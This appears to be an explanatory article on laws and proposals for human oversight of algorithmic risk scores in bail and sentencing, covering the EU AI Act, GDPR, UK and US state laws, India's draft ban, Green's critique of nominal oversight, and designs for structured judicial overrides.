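| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Adopted, but applies only from December 2027 | Be able to understand, override and stop the system | Probably |
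| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Applies since August 2026, with gaps | Explain the AI's role on request | Probably |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Binding, in force since February 2026 | Take a meaningful part, or be available afterwards | Yes, through separate provisions for criminal justice |
| Illinois pretrial law | Binding, in force since 2023 | Have more than a risk score before denying release | No, only bail |
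| Virginia House Bill 1642 | Binding, in force since July 2025 | Take part in the decision | Yes |
| UNESCO court guidelines | Guidance only | Follow 15 general principles | Yes |
| India's draft court regulations | Draft of June 2026 | Make every judicial decision without risk scores | Yes |

### A human somewhere in the decision

The GDPR was the model for many later laws. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree. The right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises.

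In the EU, criminal justice falls under the Law Enforcement Directive rather than the GDPR. Article 11 requires member states to ban solely automated decisions that seriously harm someone's interests, unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. Under EU data protection law, a country could therefore in principle let an algorithm set sentences if its law allowed each person to ask for a human review.

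The right to an independent tribunal would be a bigger obstacle. Margaret Satterthwaite, the United Nations special rapporteur on the independence of judges, has argued that this right requires access to a human judge, according to HackerNoon.

The word "solely" makes both European rules easy to avoid. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) points out that a human already makes the final decision in most high-stakes uses, so the rules rarely apply. An agency can also avoid them by adding a nominal reviewer. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

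In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice closed part of the gap. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a low score for a woman, and the bank refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a number and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the score, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

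The ruling interprets the GDPR, so it does not settle what the similar wording in the Directive means for criminal courts. If judges extended it to sentencing, the result would depend largely on how they measured reliance. Virginia's judges followed fewer than half of the recommendations to divert people from prison, which does not seem to amount to drawing strongly on them. English courts usually impose custody when a probation officer proposes it, so a court there would have to find out how much the score influenced the officer.

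### British and American rules

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote its rules on automated decisions in 2025. Under the new Act, a decision is solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in making it. Anyone applying that test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

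The Act also relaxes the restriction on automated decisions. Organisations may now make most significant decisions automatically if they tell the person affected and let them respond, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as race or health. Similar provisions cover criminal justice authorities. For many decisions, the law therefore requires human involvement only afterwards, and only if the person asks for it.

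American states have no common rule. Illinois forbids judges to deny pretrial release solely because of a risk assessment tool, but does not apply the same limit when they grant release. Virginia requires a human, either the judge or another responsible official, to make decisions about pretrial release, sentencing, probation and parole. Defendants there may raise any objection to a tool's recommendation that the law already permits.

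Illinois's restriction would not prevent automatic release of the kind Kentucky uses, since the formula only lets people out. Virginia's would seem to require a human even for release, if the formula counts as an AI tool. Neither state defines how closely the human must review the case, so a judge who approved a recommendation after ten seconds might well comply.

Since 2019, Idaho has barred developers of pretrial tools from relying on trade secrets to withhold how the tools work, and has allowed defendants to inspect the calculations behind their own scores. A similar rule for sentencing in Wisconsin would have given Loomis much of what he asked for.

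### What the AI Act adds for courts

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and Annex III lists many of these systems by use. One entry covers AI that helps a judicial authority interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. Another covers tools that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending. The Act bans predicting crimes based solely on profiling or personality traits.

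A risk score for a sentencing judge probably falls under the entry for courts, although that entry does not mention risk scores. A simple points formula might fall outside the Act, because the Act is not meant to cover software that only applies rules written by people. It is unclear whether this exclusion would cover a tool like the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), whose points came from statistical analysis.

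According to the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), keeping a human in the decision does not exempt a tool from being classified as high-risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that this is because human involvement does not change what the system is for. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, enough human involvement takes a decision outside the restriction on solely automated decisions.

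Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The person in charge must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign human oversight to someone with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Holistic AI, a compliance company.

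These duties make oversight possible, but they do not require proof that the overseer catches errors. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes setting a clear standard for effective oversight as an unsolved problem, and compliance tests as likely to be complex. Awareness of automation bias may also help little, since written warnings did not help people with jury experience spot wrong predictions.

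The oversight duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, partly because technical standards were late. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply for tools already in use by the 2027 date, provided the design does not change significantly.

This extension could discourage prison services from fixing biased tools. A service that left its tool unchanged could wait until 2030 to meet the full requirements, while one that redesigned its tool in 2028 would have to meet them straight away. It is debatable whether giving new weights to the same facts counts as a significant change.

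Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions taken "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, so it applies even if a human makes the decision.

This right has applied since 2 August 2026, because the July amendment postponed only three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, as Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows. But those sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a court could argue that the right does not cover any system until December 2027. They also include the duty to tell people that a high-risk system played a part in their case. Until that duty applies, the AI Act may entitle a sentenced person to an explanation without requiring anyone to tell him that such a system was used. Article 86 also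 does not give anyone the power to change the sentence.

### Guidance from UNESCO and a ban proposed in India

In December 2025, UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, published guidelines for courts. Their 15 principles cover AI tools from development to use, but are not binding on courts. UNESCO's 2024 survey suggests that practice is far from the AI Act's ideal of a trained overseer. HackerNoon reports that 44% of the judges, lawyers and other judicial workers who answered had used AI tools, but only 9% had received any training or information about them.

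India's Supreme Court has proposed much stricter rules in draft regulations dated 3 June 2026. The draft would require AI to remain "strictly subservient to human judgment", according to *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (rawveg, 2026), a blog post that quotes it. Courts could use AI for scheduling, transcription, translation and legal research, but not to sentence anyone, predict reoffending or assess eligibility for bail. No authority could relax these bans. The draft was open for public consultation and has no force unless the court adopts it.

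The Indian draft would prevent judges from deferring to the score by not showing it to them. They would also lose any useful information it contains, and their own mistakes in predicting risk would go uncorrected. The proposal comes from a court system already short of time, with more than 56 million pending cases.

### Green's case against relying on the human

Except for India's draft, these rules let courts use a risk score if a human remains involved. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents that take this approach. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" oversight. His argument against them runs:

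1. The policies allow risky algorithms on the condition that a human oversees them.
2. Most research finds that people cannot reliably tell an algorithm's good outputs from its bad ones.
3. The human therefore does not remove the risk that justified the condition.
4. The condition still reassures the public, and it shifts blame from the people who chose the algorithm to the person using it.

Common remedies for weak oversight do not seem to help much. Green cites studies in which explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and others in which automation bias persisted after training. He also thinks the job of overseeing an algorithm is badly conceived. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes, which is harder than making a prediction themselves.

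Green's example of shifted blame comes from Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The companies behind the system also blamed its users. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, and he and other leaders had chosen to use it.

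After a bad sentence, the agency that bought the risk score could similarly point out that the judge was free to ignore it, and the judge could answer that she would have imposed the same sentence without it.

The second step of the argument is too strong if it means that nobody can oversee an algorithm. A tenth of the judges in the mid-Atlantic bail study improved on their algorithm. In child protection, call screeners were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) cites this result alongside the study in which screeners narrowed the racial gap in investigations from 20% to 9%.

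Green knew of the first child protection study and treated it as an exception. But his conclusion does not depend on every overseer failing. If oversight works only in some places, a law that assumes it works everywhere is still a poor safeguard, and an agency should have to show that oversight works in the setting where it plans to use the algorithm.

### Evidence and approval before use

Green would replace these policies with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for an important decision, an agency would have to justify it in a written report. The report would first rule out uses that are unacceptable however accurate the algorithm is, which in Green's view include police facial recognition. It would then assess how much discretion the decision requires and how far the algorithm can be trusted, given the stakes. Trust depends on rigorous tests of accuracy and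 fairness and on public access to the code and data. The two assessments lead to a default:

| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only the algorithm decides | A human decides, with the algorithm only if research shows a benefit |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | A human decides, with the algorithm only if research shows a benefit | A human decides alone |

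Under Green's proposal, an agency that wants a human and an algorithm to work together must show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests laboratory experiments, first with ordinary people, because those studies are cheap and quick, and then with the professionals who would use the tool. The agency would keep monitoring after adoption, for instance by checking overrides for racial disparities.

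The agency would then publish the report and need democratic approval before using the algorithm. Green's model for local governments is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission for surveillance technology after a public report and meeting. State and federal agencies could publish a proposal, take comments and explain how they addressed them, as they already do when making regulations.

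Choosing a prison term requires a lot of discretion, so under Green's scheme the judge would decide without a score unless research showed that scores helped. COMPAS would fail the test of trust because its formula is secret. The PSA's formula is public, but the Dane County trial found no measurable improvement in the judge's decisions, and the county was already using the tool when it ran the trial.

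Laboratory evidence may be a poor guide to what judges will do. People recruited online moved their judgments more than halfway towards the COMPAS scores they saw, while Pennsylvania's judges ignored their sentencing tool. A limited trial in real cases would be more convincing, but it would require a temporary exception to Green's rule that approval must come before any use.

Democratic approval also does not guarantee a good formula, as the 100-to-1 crack ratio showed. It does make leaders answer for choosing the algorithm, which is Green's main concern.

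Green's scheme requires an agency to justify using an algorithm, but it doesn't require evidence that the judges the algorithm would assist decide well. If those judges currently decide poorly, people suffer while the agency gathers evidence. Green replies that a government can reject an algorithm and still pursue other reforms.

### An experiment with two equally good scores

Lee and colleagues tested how much an expert's decision depends on which score she sees. They worked with a selective American university that gave admissions officers a score from 1 to 10 for each applicant, based on the predicted chance of admission. The researchers built two models from the same kinds of facts but slightly different past data. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores to more than 70% of applicants.

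Officers saw a score from one of two models, chosen at random for each of 19,545 applications in the 2021–22 admissions cycle. This avoided the ethical problem of showing experts false scores, because the researchers had no reason to think either model was worse.

The more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission, even when the two scores were far apart. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers treated the score as one input among many, but the result would look much the same if the officers had ignored it. The result also does not show that their decisions were good, because there is no agreed answer to who deserves a place.

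The experiment is sometimes relevant to proposals to tell experts how uncertain a prediction is, but it did not test those proposals. The officers saw a single score for each applicant, with no range or warning that another model disagreed.

Judges may be easier to sway than these admissions officers. The university attached no recommendation to its scores, whereas in Kentucky a recommendation changed bail decisions even when judges already knew the risk label. Admissions officers also read essays and reference letters, while a bail judge may have only a few minutes and a short file. A court could measure how much a score sways judges by building two equally accurate risk scores and randomly choosing which one the judge sees. Cases in which only one of the scores was above the cutoff would show how often a person's liberty depends on an arbitrary choice between models.

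### Six designs for structured overrides

Courts could also change how judges override a score. None of the following designs appears to have had a randomised trial in a criminal court:

| Design | What it could catch | What it would miss | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasons for overrides | Overrides based on habit or a false fact | Wrong recommendations that the judge accepts | Some courts and agencies require them; effect on accuracy untested in courts |
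| Overrides only towards leniency | Scores that are too high | Scores that are too low | Untested in courts |
| A second reviewer | One person's oversight | Mistakes that both people make | Indirect evidence from child protection; untested in courts for risk scores |
| Published override records | Patterns across many cases | A single wrong sentence | Untested in courts |
| Extra review of uncertain cases | Labels that depend on a point or two | Confident scores based on false records | Untested in courts |
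| Scheduled recalibration | Errors affecting a whole group | A mistake in one person's file | Effect on sentences untested |

Some of these requirements would be easy to test. A court could require written reasons only in even-numbered cases, which is how Dane County tested its printout.

Written reasons would help an agency find faults in the formula, such as counting a missed court date against someone who was in custody. But if judges must give reasons only for overrides, following the score becomes easier than overriding it. In the earlier example, a judge's 200 overrides fix 120 errors and create 80, which raises the number of correct decisions from 700 to 740. If the paperwork made her drop half of each kind of override, the total would fall to 720. For a judge whose overrides fix 60 errors and create 140, the same change would raise the total from 620 to 660. Requiring reasons for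 a random sample of the recommendations a judge follows would reduce the pressure to agree.

**Allowing overrides only towards leniency** would make the recommendation an upper limit. In Dane County, this rule would have blocked the 7% of decisions in which the judge was harsher than the PSA and allowed the 17% in which the judge was more lenient. It would also stop judges from rejecting lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants, as happened in Kentucky, though they could still be more lenient than the recommendation more often for white defendants.

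If judges may lower a recommendation but not raise it, they cannot give a dangerous person with a low score a harsher sentence than recommended, even with clear evidence of a threat. Officials might also set recommendations higher because they expect judges to reduce them. The rule suits people who think needless imprisonment is a worse mistake than failing to prevent a crime. Someone who thinks failing to prevent a crime is much worse would want evidence that lenient overrides are usually right before limiting judges to them.

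The AI Act provides a precedent for requiring a second reviewer. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The requirement does not cover risk scores, and the copy of the article published by DATUREX shows an exception for law enforcement where the law considers the two-person check disproportionate.

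If one reviewer recognises 50 of 100 wrong recommendations and another independently recognises half of the rest, 25 remain. If the second reviewer sees the first one's decision and tends to agree, she might find only five more, leaving 45. She should therefore decide before seeing the first decision. The court would pay for twice the work, and a defendant might wait in jail for the second opinion.

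Published override records could reveal a judge who is harsher with one group, or a county that ignores the tool. Figures for a judge with ten overrides a year would mostly reflect chance, so a court would have to combine several years. Publicity could also distort decisions. Just before an election, bail judges were more likely to follow recommendations to detain, and a public table with their names might have a similar effect all year. Giving each judge her own figures in private and publishing only the court's totals would lower that risk but also weaken public scrutiny.

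With extra review of uncertain cases, judges would spend more time on people whose scores are near a cutoff or about whom equally accurate models disagree. Reviewers who decide for themselves when to intervene may choose badly. Lee and colleagues cite an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene when recommendations were least accurate.

Suppose the algorithm is wrong about 90 of the 200 people near the cutoff and 210 of the other 800. Reviewing only the 200 would take a fifth of the time needed to review everyone, but it would cover only 30% of the errors. It would also miss someone whose score is far above the cutoff because his file contains another man's convictions. A court would still need to let defendants dispute their records when their scores are far from the cutoff.

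**Scheduled recalibration** would require an agency to check the formula at fixed intervals instead of waiting for a scandal. It corrects only later cases, and it can change people's scores for no good reason. The two admissions models differed only because their past data differed slightly, and refitting a risk score every year could similarly change how defendants rank. Two people with identical records might then get different labels because one was sentenced in December and the other in January. An agency could limit this by changing the formula only when the new version is clearly better, and by keeping every old version so that a defendant can have his score recalculated under both the old and new versions.
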